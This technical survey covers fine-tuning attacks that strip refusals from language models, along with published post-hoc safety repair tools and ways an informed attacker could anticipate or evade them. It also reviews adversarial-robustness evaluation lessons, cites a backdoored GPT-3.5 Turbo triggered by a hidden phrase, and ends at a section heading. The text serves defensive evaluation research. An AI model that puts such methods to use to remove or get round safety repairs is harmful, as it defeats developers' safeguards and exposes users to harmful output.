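# Adaptive attackers against published safety repair tools for language models

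## Fine-tuning, safety loss and repair

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model is fluent but will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then add safety training. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as supervised training on example responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. The finished model helps with ordinary requests and refuses those that break the developer's policy.

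Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task, such as summarising medical notes. It can also remove the model's refusals of harmful requests, sometimes unintentionally. Post-hoc safety repair aims to restore those refusals while keeping what the model learned from fine-tuning. Researchers publish their repair tools, so people who want harmful models can study them too.

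### What fine-tuning changes

Write θ for the weights of the safety-trained model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Given example inputs uᵢ and desired responses aᵢ, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

which is to say, the change that makes the desired responses most probable. Nothing in this sum concerns refusal unless the examples do. Refusal survives to the extent that the new weights happen to leave it alone.

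Most of the models at issue here come from a cheaper form of fine-tuning. A network stores its weights in matrices, and full fine-tuning can alter every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead froze each original matrix W₀, of size d × k, and trained two thin matrices beside it: B, of size d × r, and A, of size r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. The new matrix is W₀ + ΔW, where the weight change is

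ΔW = BA.

(In practice, the product is also multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.) With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072, or 1/128 as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The file that holds these thin matrices is a LoRA adapter. A user can merge it into the original model by adding BA and remove it by subtracting BA.

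Anyone with the original and fine-tuned weights can compute the weight change ΔW exactly. Removing all of it restores the original model, including its refusals, but loses everything the fine-tuning taught. To improve on this, a repair tool must alter ΔW, or change the model in some other way, so that the refusals return and most of the new skill remains.

### How few examples it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5. Ten training examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 in fees. On the Llama model, ten examples raised it from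 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred to 80%.

Those models are old, but newer ones have not fared better. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a similar attack on six open models from four families. Before the attack, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test requests; after training on a hundred harmful examples, none refused more than 6%. Five examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B, while OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B withstood ten and failed at twenty-five. Microsoft (2026) reported that training on a single prompt reliably removed the safety behaviour of 15 models.

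Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of responses given the highest harmfulness grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2-7b-Chat. (GPT-3.5 Turbo starts at 5.5% here rather than the earlier 1.8% because it ran under a different standing instruction.) The damage is milder than with harmful examples, but users can cause it by accident. Attackers can also use benign data deliberately. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benign dataset designed to do this, which substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed models from the Gemini and GPT families. Filtering harmful text out of the training data is therefore not a sufficient defense.

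Qi and colleagues took their result as a sign that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model, which would explain why refusal is so easy to lose. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), separates two effects. The model gets worse at reproducing the safe answers from its safety training, and it gets better at producing harmful answers, even to questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

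Some evidence suggests that much of the mechanism behind refusal survives fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model at a single layer, token by token. When that layer was deep enough, refusal returned, even though the damaged model's later layers kept their altered weights. They also found that a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still largely rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged model. This second finding is weaker evidence, because base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well. The distinction therefore probably comes from pre-training and doesn't show much about whether safety training left a trace. Still, damage of this kind leaves some of the original mechanism for repair methods to use.

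### Before, during and after

A defender can step in at three points. Before fine-tuning, the developer can change the safety training to make refusal harder to remove through later training. Methods designed to preserve refusal while an attacker fine-tunes the released weights are called durable safeguards.

During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can filter the data, restrict which weights may change, or mix in examples of refusal. Qi and colleagues tested the third method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding a hundred safe examples to a hundred harmful ones reduced the share of top-graded harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. GradShield, a filter built by Hu, Huang and colleagues, estimates how much each training example would erode safety and removes the worst. In their tests, it kept the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 6%.

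Repair takes place after fine-tuning. The most obvious form is realignment, which trains the model further on examples of safe behaviour. Huang and colleagues note that companies offering fine-tuning as a service usually avoid it, because repeating the safety training for every customer costs too much and may make the model worse at the task the customer paid for. Many repair tools therefore edit the weights directly, with little or no retraining.

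For many users, the third point, after fine-tuning, is the only one available. Someone who downloads a finished adapter had no say in the original model's safety training, did not run the fine-tuning, and often lacks the data for either. By then the damage is already in the weights, and its cause may be unknown. The user also cannot rely on a defence from an earlier stage, because *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

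### Who moves last

From here on, "the publisher" is whoever fine-tunes a model or adapter and releases it, whether carelessly or with harmful intent. "The repairer" is whoever applies a repair tool before using the model or serving it to others. What an attacker gains from reading the tool depends on the order in which the two act.

Suppose first that the repairer moves last. The publisher knows which repair is coming and prepares the weights accordingly, but has no access to them after release. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting of this kind. A practitioner who needs a medical or legal model downloads a LoRA adapter from a public hub and passes it through NeWTral, a network trained to correct an adapter's weights. Across seven base models, adding an adapter trained only on domain data led to answers to 69.8% of harmful requests, compared with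 1.4% for the same adapter trained with safety examples mixed in. Base models have no refusals to lose, so the gap measures safety that the adapter did not add. NeWTral cut the average share of harmful requests answered from about 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the domain knowledge.

These figures apply to a publisher who is careless, or malicious but unaware of the tool. Arazzi and colleagues exclude a publisher who optimises the adapter against NeWTral from the threat they claim to prevent, though they measure that case separately. The case is plausible because they intend NeWTral as a public download, so a publisher can run it on an adapter before release and see what a repairer would get. Such a publisher is an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A fixed attack is chosen without regard to the defence, and success against it is much weaker evidence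 that the defence works.

If a repaired model's weights are public, an attacker can download them and resume training after the repair. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with safety training, and Microsoft later included it among the 15 models that lost their safety behaviour after training on one prompt. No repair tool had been applied to gpt-oss-20b, but a repaired model with public weights would be open to the same attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists undoing earlier safety fine-tuning among the ways malicious users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models.

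*A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker chooses the data, the training objective and the length of training after the defence is fixed. A repair that survives a hundred steps of further training may fail at a thousand, and the defender cannot stop the attacker at a hundred. Developers seldom publish adversarial fine-tuning tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone such tests before release.

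What a repair must withstand depends on whether the attacker acts before or after it. An attacker who acts first must publish an adapter that is useful enough for people to download and whose harmful behaviour survives the repair tool. The repairer can inspect the result and discard it. An attacker who acts last has nobody to deceive and only needs the model to remain competent. If the repairer keeps the weights on a private server, this attacker cannot train the model, so a repair that further fine-tuning would undo may be adequate.

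### Measuring a repair

Three quantities describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The refusal rate is the share it explicitly declines. Utility is how well the model does the legitimate tasks it is meant for, for instance the percentage of test questions it gets right.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, so reporting only one of them can mislead. The invented figures below, for 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate tasks, illustrate this. They assume that a program detects refusals by searching for stock apologies, a common method.

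| Model | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before repair | 85% | 10% | 80% |
| Repaired, outputs only nonsense | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired, declines every request | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Repaired, outputs nonsense for harmful requests only | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Repaired, apologises and then answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Repaired, works as intended | 4% | 93% | 78% |

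Attack success rate, refusal rate and utility each catch a failure that the other two miss. Attack success rate alone would rank a model that outputs only nonsense above one that works. Adding the refusal rate exposes that model, but a model that refuses every request would then look perfect unless utility is also measured. Attack success rate and utility without the refusal rate would favour a model that outputs nonsense whenever a request is harmful, even though it has not recovered refusal. Leaving out the attack success rate would favour a model that apologises before giving a harmful answer.

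The same disagreements occur in real data. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests both by refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them. In 92% of the disagreements, Llama Guard rated the response safe although it contained no refusal phrase. Some of these responses sensibly restated the request and remarked that it was illegal. The other 736 responses contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them unsafe.

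To exclude nonsense, Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if its wording was reasonably predictable to the original model. This check can still miss a sentence repeated endlessly, because such text is very predictable. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, and found that one repair scored 98% on refusal but turned away 66% of the harmless test prompts. A utility score based only on mathematics problems, for example, could miss this, so a utility test should include everyday requests that merely sound dangerous.

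Attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable either. Huang and colleagues found that some researchers scored responses with a classifier, some with a five-point grade from GPT-4, and some by searching for fixed phrases. The choice of test requests matters as much as the scoring. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. On harmful requests without the trigger, 4.2% of its responses received the top harm grade, close to the original model's 1.8%, but this rose to 63.3% when the trigger was added to the same requests.

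## How published repair tools work

Every repair tool needs a record of what safe behaviour looked like. This may be the original model's weights, a set of refusals, a collection of harmful texts, or the original model's internal activity on dangerous requests. The record limits what the tool can restore, and it matters to an attacker because much of it is public.

Most developers of these tools tested them by fine-tuning a model on task data mixed with harmful examples, applying the repair, and measuring utility and the attack success rate, which many of them call the harmful score. The percentages below are comparable within a paper but rarely between papers.

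### Projection and truncation

*Safe LoRA* (2024) is the origin of the projection family. The tool takes a LoRA adapter and two versions of the model underneath it, one with safety training (usually the released chat model) and one without (usually the base model). For each layer it computes

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

which records how safety training moved that layer's weights. The premise is that these directions are the ones that matter for safety. A weight change that stays within them should be harmless, and one that departs from them is suspect.

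The tool then builds a matrix C from V. An exact projection onto V's directions would be V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Safe LoRA uses a cheaper stand-in,

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. In the product CΔW, a direction in the layer's output counts for more the further safety training moved the layer along it, and directions that safety training never touched disappear. The tool compares ΔW with CΔW by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the similarity falls below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise the layer keeps its original change. The output is an adapter of the same size, and the procedure needs no data and no training.

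The developers tested Safe LoRA against fixed attacks, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on purely harmful or mixed data. They reported that it lowered safety risk, kept task performance intact, and outperformed two earlier defences that add safety examples to the training data. However, its results depend heavily on τ. To compare Safe LoRA with the rival tool presented in *SafeMERGE* (2025), researchers had to search for a suitable value between 0.1 and 1.0.

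Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, kept the premise and softened the operation. A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so they extract two sets of directions from V, one for each side. They keep only the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of V's energy (the sum of its squared entries). This cut is necessary, because a V of full rank spans every direction, and an exact projection onto all of them would change nothing. They then split the weight change into four blocks: the part inside both sets, the part inside the output set only, the part inside the input set only, and the part outside both. The first block passes unchanged. The tool multiplies each other block b by

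γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b / E_ref),

where E_b is the block's energy and E_ref is the energy of the first block plus 5% of the total. This factor is the exact solution of a minimisation that weighs closeness to the original adapter against energy outside the safety directions.

If 5% of an adapter's energy lies inside both sets, 10% in each of the mixed blocks and 75% outside both, E_ref is 10%. The tool then halves the mixed blocks and shrinks the outside block to about 12% of its size. If 70% of the energy lies inside both sets and 10% in each other block, E_ref is 75% and the smaller blocks keep 88% of their size. Finally, the tool rewrites the result as two thin matrices of the original rank.

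Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe. This raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6%, and CSULoRA then cut it to 1.7%. The repair also lowered instruction-following accuracy from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the original model's 73.6%. On Gemma-3-4B, CSULoRA cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 1.4%, and accuracy rose slightly. Safe LoRA at its default threshold cut the rate to 4.0% on the Gemma model but left it at 62.1% on the Llama model, no better than no repair.

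The scoring program for these results looked only for refusal phrases, so it can count an apologetic harmful answer as a refusal. The safety directions are only an estimate, because V contains everything that changed between the base model and the chat model, and the CSULoRA paper concedes that some of those changes are unrelated to safety. The paper's experiments did not test an attacker who knew about the tool.

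*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) presents DG-Hard, a tool that needs only the model before and after fine-tuning, with no estimate of safety directions. It applies singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The premise is that the new skill sits in a few strong patterns, while collateral damage sits in many weak ones that together resemble random noise. DG-Hard deletes every pattern whose singular value is below a cut-off taken from random-matrix theory, about 2.86 times the median singular value for a square matrix.

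Across 14 combinations of model and task, DG-Hard recovered on average 81% of what the models had lost on other benchmarks and kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. Abro and Tahir report that it also restored safety lost by accident through benign fine-tuning, rather than through an attack. The tool suits full fine-tuning, which they used throughout. A LoRA weight change of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so in a large matrix the median is zero and, rounding errors aside, DG-Hard would delete nothing.

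### Pruning and neuron-level restoration

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, started from the premise that particular weights produce harmful text. Removing those weights should then remove the behaviour, however the fine-tuning created it. They run the fine-tuned model on harmful questions and answers and give each weight an importance score, the size of the weight multiplied by the strength of the signal that reaches it:

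score = |w| · ‖X‖.

The tool sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, 20% of them by default. It needs a collection of harmful text but no retraining.

The results were modest. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in, the repair lowered the average attack success rate from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. On school mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%. Harsher pruning, which removed a quarter of the weights, brought the attack success rate down to 57.0% but reduced accuracy on the film reviews to about 80%.

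One of the paper's own controls weakens Antidote's premise. When the researchers scored the weights on harmless data, the average attack success rate after repair was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% for harmful data. The weights that matter for harmful text seem to be largely the same ones that matter for any text. The main experiments vary the amount of harmful data, the learning rate and the length of training. Antidote tolerates many kinds of simple attack in these experiments, but none of the attackers took the pruning rule into account.

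Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, replace damaged weights instead of deleting them. They first build a reference model that is safer than the original by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If W₀ stands for the adapter weights after a weak form of safety training and W_a for those after a stronger form, the reference is

W_e = (1 + β)W_a − βW₀,

which continues in the direction from W₀ to W_a and past it. Next they identify the weights that contribute most to the reference model's behaviour on safety data, by default 20% of them, and call these safety-critical neurons. Finally they compare these positions in the fine-tuned model and the reference, layer by layer, and copy the reference values into layers where the two differ most. The choice of layers is partly random: a layer's rank in the comparison sets the probability that the tool skips it.

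NLSR cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 61.1% to 22.8% with 1% to 30% harmful data in the film-review task, and left accuracy at 95%. With Safe LoRA, the attack success rate was 53.1% in the same test. NLSR's control supports the premise better than Antidote's did. With 5% harmful data, transplanting randomly chosen neurons reduced the attack success rate from 56.6% to 46.1%, while transplanting the selected ones reduced it to 20.4%. Yi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the procedure.

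*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the latest tool in this line, restores even less of the model. It strengthens and weakens each layer of the original model in turn and counts how often the model refuses harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as one about killing time. It then uses 100 safety examples to train a small recovery adapter on only two layers, the one that most increases refusal and the one that most suppresses it. A router compares the model's internal state on each incoming prompt with its state on reference prompts, and switches the adapter on when the prompt is closer to the harmful reference prompts than to the harmless ones.

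On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SLDR reduced the average attack success rate from 11.5% to 0.08%, and accuracy on the film reviews stayed at 92%. Antidote reached 1.5% in the same comparison but cut accuracy to 85%. SLDR preserves accuracy because ordinary task requests bypass its adapter. But the damaged model remains intact behind the router, and anyone with the files can run it without the router, so the design suits a private server better than a public release. In the main comparison, the attacker varies only the share of harmful examples in the training data.

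### Optimised perturbation

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it less harmful but also worse at its task. They assume that optimisation can find a small perturbation that disables the harmful behaviour and leaves the rest intact.

Let w be the weights and ε the perturbation. Let g(w) be the model's loss on the fine-tuning data, which is low when it does the task well, and h(w) its loss on a collection of harmful answers, which is high when it is bad at producing them. Panacea looks for the w and ε that maximise

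λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

The first term rewards a perturbation that spoils harmful answers, and the second rewards task performance. The constant λ balances them and ρ limits the size of the perturbation. For fixed w, the paper's solution is

ε = ρ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖,

a step of length ρ in the direction that increases the harmful loss fastest. Training alternates between updating w and recomputing ε, and at the end the tool adds the last ε to the weights.

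Panacea is therefore only partly post-hoc, because it searches for its addition during fine-tuning and applies it afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data can use Panacea, but someone who downloads a finished adapter cannot.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on mathematics problems with 10% harmful data. Panacea lowered the average attack success rate from 43.5% to 23.7% and average accuracy from 54.7% to 54.5%. The effect varied widely by model. The attack success rate fell from 54.4% to 15.6% on Gemma-2-9B, but only from 47.2% to 35.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which also lost 2.8 points of accuracy. The average attack success rate was 30.5% with Antidote and 44.5% with Safe LoRA, which was slightly worse than no repair.

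Panacea's effectiveness also depends on how well the defender's harmful data matches the attacker's. When both came from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers, Panacea left an attack success rate of 1.5% on a standard set of harmful requests. When the attacker's data came from another source, the rate was 41.7%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second attack was much stronger, with a success rate of 84.8% without a defence, compared with 17.7% for the first. An attacker could switch data sources without knowing anything about Panacea, but the main experiments don't test this.

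### Realignment on a handful of examples

Cost has been one of the standard objections to realignment, and two papers from 2026 largely remove it.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repair a model by training it briefly on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. They use optimisation to choose the example from 256 candidates, seeking the one that best keeps the repaired model close to the original on harmful requests and to the fine-tuned version on task requests. The paper includes the chosen example, a one-line question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal.

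They explain this in terms of gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. They found that the gradients from safety examples are concentrated in a few directions, almost exactly opposite to those from harmful examples. On this account, training on a single refusal can undo much of what a hundred harmful answers did, because they all move the weights along the same few lines.

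Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the one-example repair reduced it to 0.0%. When the attackers mixed the harmful examples into training data for a database-query task, the repair again reduced the rate to 0.0%, and task performance fell from 97.3% to 97.1%. Some other models did not reach zero, but their rates were also above zero before the attack. Mistral-7B rose from 23.6% to 98.5% under attack, and the repair brought it down to 16.4%, below its original rate. On GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on benign data, the repair cut the rate from 12.4% to 0.0%, but it used ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many.

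The same results include attacks that the researchers label "patch poisoning" and "paraphrase". The names suggest that the training data was written with the repair example in mind. If so, the paper tests at least a weak form of adaptive attack. Llama returned to 0.0% after all of them, and Mistral to between 16.4% and 22.8%.

The repair looks less complete in another team's tests. When the SLDR team (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) ran the one-example method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average attack success rate from 11.5% to 4.1%. On a model fine-tuned with no harmful data, the rate rose from 1.6% to 3.4%.

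Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied accidental damage to a model's safety. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which brought its attack success rate to 0%, and then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions. The rate rose to 85.7% in one version and 59.6% in another. Ten safety examples were enough to bring it back to 0%. When the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary instructions instead of 100, fifty safety examples were enough. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady or improved during the repair, but one version lost 10.6 points on a test of yes/no questions.

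Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Two experiments support this. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the damaged model restored 97% of its preference for refusing over complying. Starting each response with an apology, with no change to the weights, cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that much of the original refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data here was innocent, so the experiments involve no attacker, informed or not.

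The timing of the safety examples seems to matter more than their number. Qi and colleagues mixed a hundred safe examples into fine-tuning and got only partial protection. Ten examples, or even one, worked better when added after fine-tuning. The models and judges differ between these results, but the pattern suggests that the most recent training dominates, which is a problem for a repaired model if an attacker can train it next.

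### Repair during quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for instance 8 bits instead of 16, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Many deployed models go through this step anyway, and *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to repair safety.

They start with the original, safe model and record its activations, the internal numbers that each layer produces, on harmless and malicious prompts. For each layer they fit a simple linear classifier that separates the two groups. Fine-tuning pushes the groups closer together, and the premise of the tool is that pulling them apart again will bring refusals back. Quantization involves a number of adjustable scaling and clipping values, and Q-realign tunes these with two goals. On harmless prompts, each layer's output should stay as close as possible to that of the fine-tuned model. On malicious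 prompts, the tool minimises

log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the layer's quantized activation, and w and b define the classifier. The expression shrinks as h moves deeper into the malicious side of the boundary. The output is a compressed model with its refusals largely restored.

The premise is in slight tension with Lee and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless prompts remain largely distinguishable inside a damaged model. Both can be true, because the two groups can move closer together while keeping their order. But base models also separate the prompts, so separation alone can't produce a refusal.

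On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with up to 20% harmful data, Tan and colleagues' tool reduced the average attack success rate from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. In the same test, the attack success rate was 30.5% after repair with Safe LoRA and 22.4% with Panacea. On Gemma-2-9B, Tan and colleagues' tool reduced the rate from 67.1% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. As with Antidote and Panacea, the attacks in the main experiments differ only in their data, not in what the attacker knows about the defence.

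### What publication gives away

Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and DG-Hard are fixed formulas, and a publisher usually has every input they require, so the publisher can compute the repaired weights exactly before release. Antidote, Panacea and Q-realign depend on sample prompts or texts that a repairer could keep private. Keeping them private may not help much, since the published versions of Antidote and Panacea both draw on the BeaverTails dataset, which a publisher can also use. NLSR adds a random choice of layers, but the probabilities are published. Tools such as NeWTral and HyperSafe use a trained network instead of a formula, and its output is no harder to predict if the network's weights are public.

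| Family | Premise | What a reader of the paper or code learns |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (Safe LoRA, CSULoRA) | Safe weight changes stay within the directions in which safety training moved the model | Those directions, which anyone can compute from public base and chat models, and how much of any given adapter will survive |
| Truncation (DG-Hard) | The new skill sits in the strong patterns of the weight change and the damage in the weak ones | The exact cut-off, and that everything above it passes unchanged |
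| Pruning (Antidote) | A limited set of weights produces harmful text | The scoring rule and the share of weights removed, and so roughly which weights will go |
| Neuron and layer restoration (NLSR, SLDR) | Refusal depends on identifiable neurons or layers | How the tool locates them, the odds that it repairs a given layer (NLSR), and the rule for switching the repair on (SLDR) |
| Optimised perturbation (Panacea) | A small change to the weights can disable harmful behaviour and spare the task | The direction of the change, given similar harmful data, and the limit on its size |
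| Realignment on few examples (*Safety at One Shot*, *When Safety Routing Breaks*) | Refusal survives in a suppressed form, and a small push in the right direction restores it | The kind of example used and, for the one-example method, its exact text, which allows a full rehearsal of the repair |
| Quantization (Q-realign) | Separating malicious from harmless activations brings refusals back | How to fit equivalent classifiers on the public original model, and which activations the tool will try to move |

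## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Developers cannot release a repair tool to the public without also giving it to attackers. Cryptographers have long worked under the same condition. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Users can replace a leaked key more easily than the whole method.

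In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed set of random numbers that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who knows what an output should have been can recover the numbers by subtracting it from the output the system returned.

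During years of work on adversarial examples, many defences passed their developers' tests and then failed. Machine-learning researchers learned from this to test a defence against an attacker who knows it.

### Attacks that failed for the wrong reason

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with small changes that make a neural network misclassify it. To find one, researchers typically choose a loss function, whose value rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. They compute the gradient, which shows what small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. They make that change and repeat the process, keeping the total change under a fixed limit. A defence can disrupt this search without removing the adversarial examples.

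Defensive distillation, an early case, was a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced new attacks that succeeded against it every time. Distillation had made the network's raw scores roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients usually rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Several older attacks therefore had no direction to follow. One of these attacks would have worked again if the attacker had divided the scores by a hundred.

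In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images against three attackers. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew the method but not the trained detector's parameters, and the third knew everything about the detector. Six detectors did much worse than their developers had believed even against the first attacker, who only had to use a stronger attack than the one in the original tests. None of the ten withstood the third attacker.

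One of the detectors relied on principal component analysis, which describes an image as a sum of patterns, starting with those that vary most across ordinary images. In adversarial images of handwritten digits, the last patterns were unusually strong. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' borders, which are almost always blank in that dataset but which typical attacks alter. They then built adversarial images using only the earlier patterns, and the detector missed them. The detector had measured a real side effect of the attacks in use, but an attacker who knew about it could avoid it.

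Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the more general problem its name. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design leaves an attacker without useful gradients to follow. This can happen in three ways:

- The defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient.
- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed from one run misleads.
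- The computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as robust against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

One of their techniques also matters for repair tools, many of which contain hard cut-offs. When a defence includes such a cut-off, or any other step without a usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step to compute the output but substitutes a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration of the attack but good enough over many iterations. One of the seven defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones. The network had kept 50% accuracy under the developers' attack, and this technique reduced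 it to 0%.

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the claimed level. An adaptive test can therefore distinguish stronger defences from weaker ones.

They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

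- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network's internals does better than one with access.
- An attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

In each of the five signs, an attack achieves less than it should, or no more than a weaker attack, which suggests that it is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the absence of these signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test.

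### The evaluation checklist

The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Its most important items are these:

- State a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Design attacks specifically for the defence, and aim them at the whole system rather than one part of it.
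- Check that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack more successful. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Use attacks that differ in kind, including at least one that needs no gradients.
- Remove parts of the defence and confirm that the attack then succeeds.
- Report how well the system performs when nobody is attacking it.
- Release the code and the trained model.

The last item saves other researchers a lot of work. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

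Carlini and colleagues also explain why a large number of ordinary tests cannot replace an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker searches for the case that fails instead of sampling at random. Carlini and colleagues also think that testing against attackers who do not know about the defence is of very limited use.

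The checklist's writers warn readers not to follow it mechanically, and call it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. The checklist is useful because it catches common mistakes, which people still make. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. The paper also lists checklist items that Sabre's developers had skipped, including running an adaptive attack. Their own results contained a warning sign, since the network was more accurate against a hundred-step attack than against a single-step one.

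### Thirteen defences that came with better tests

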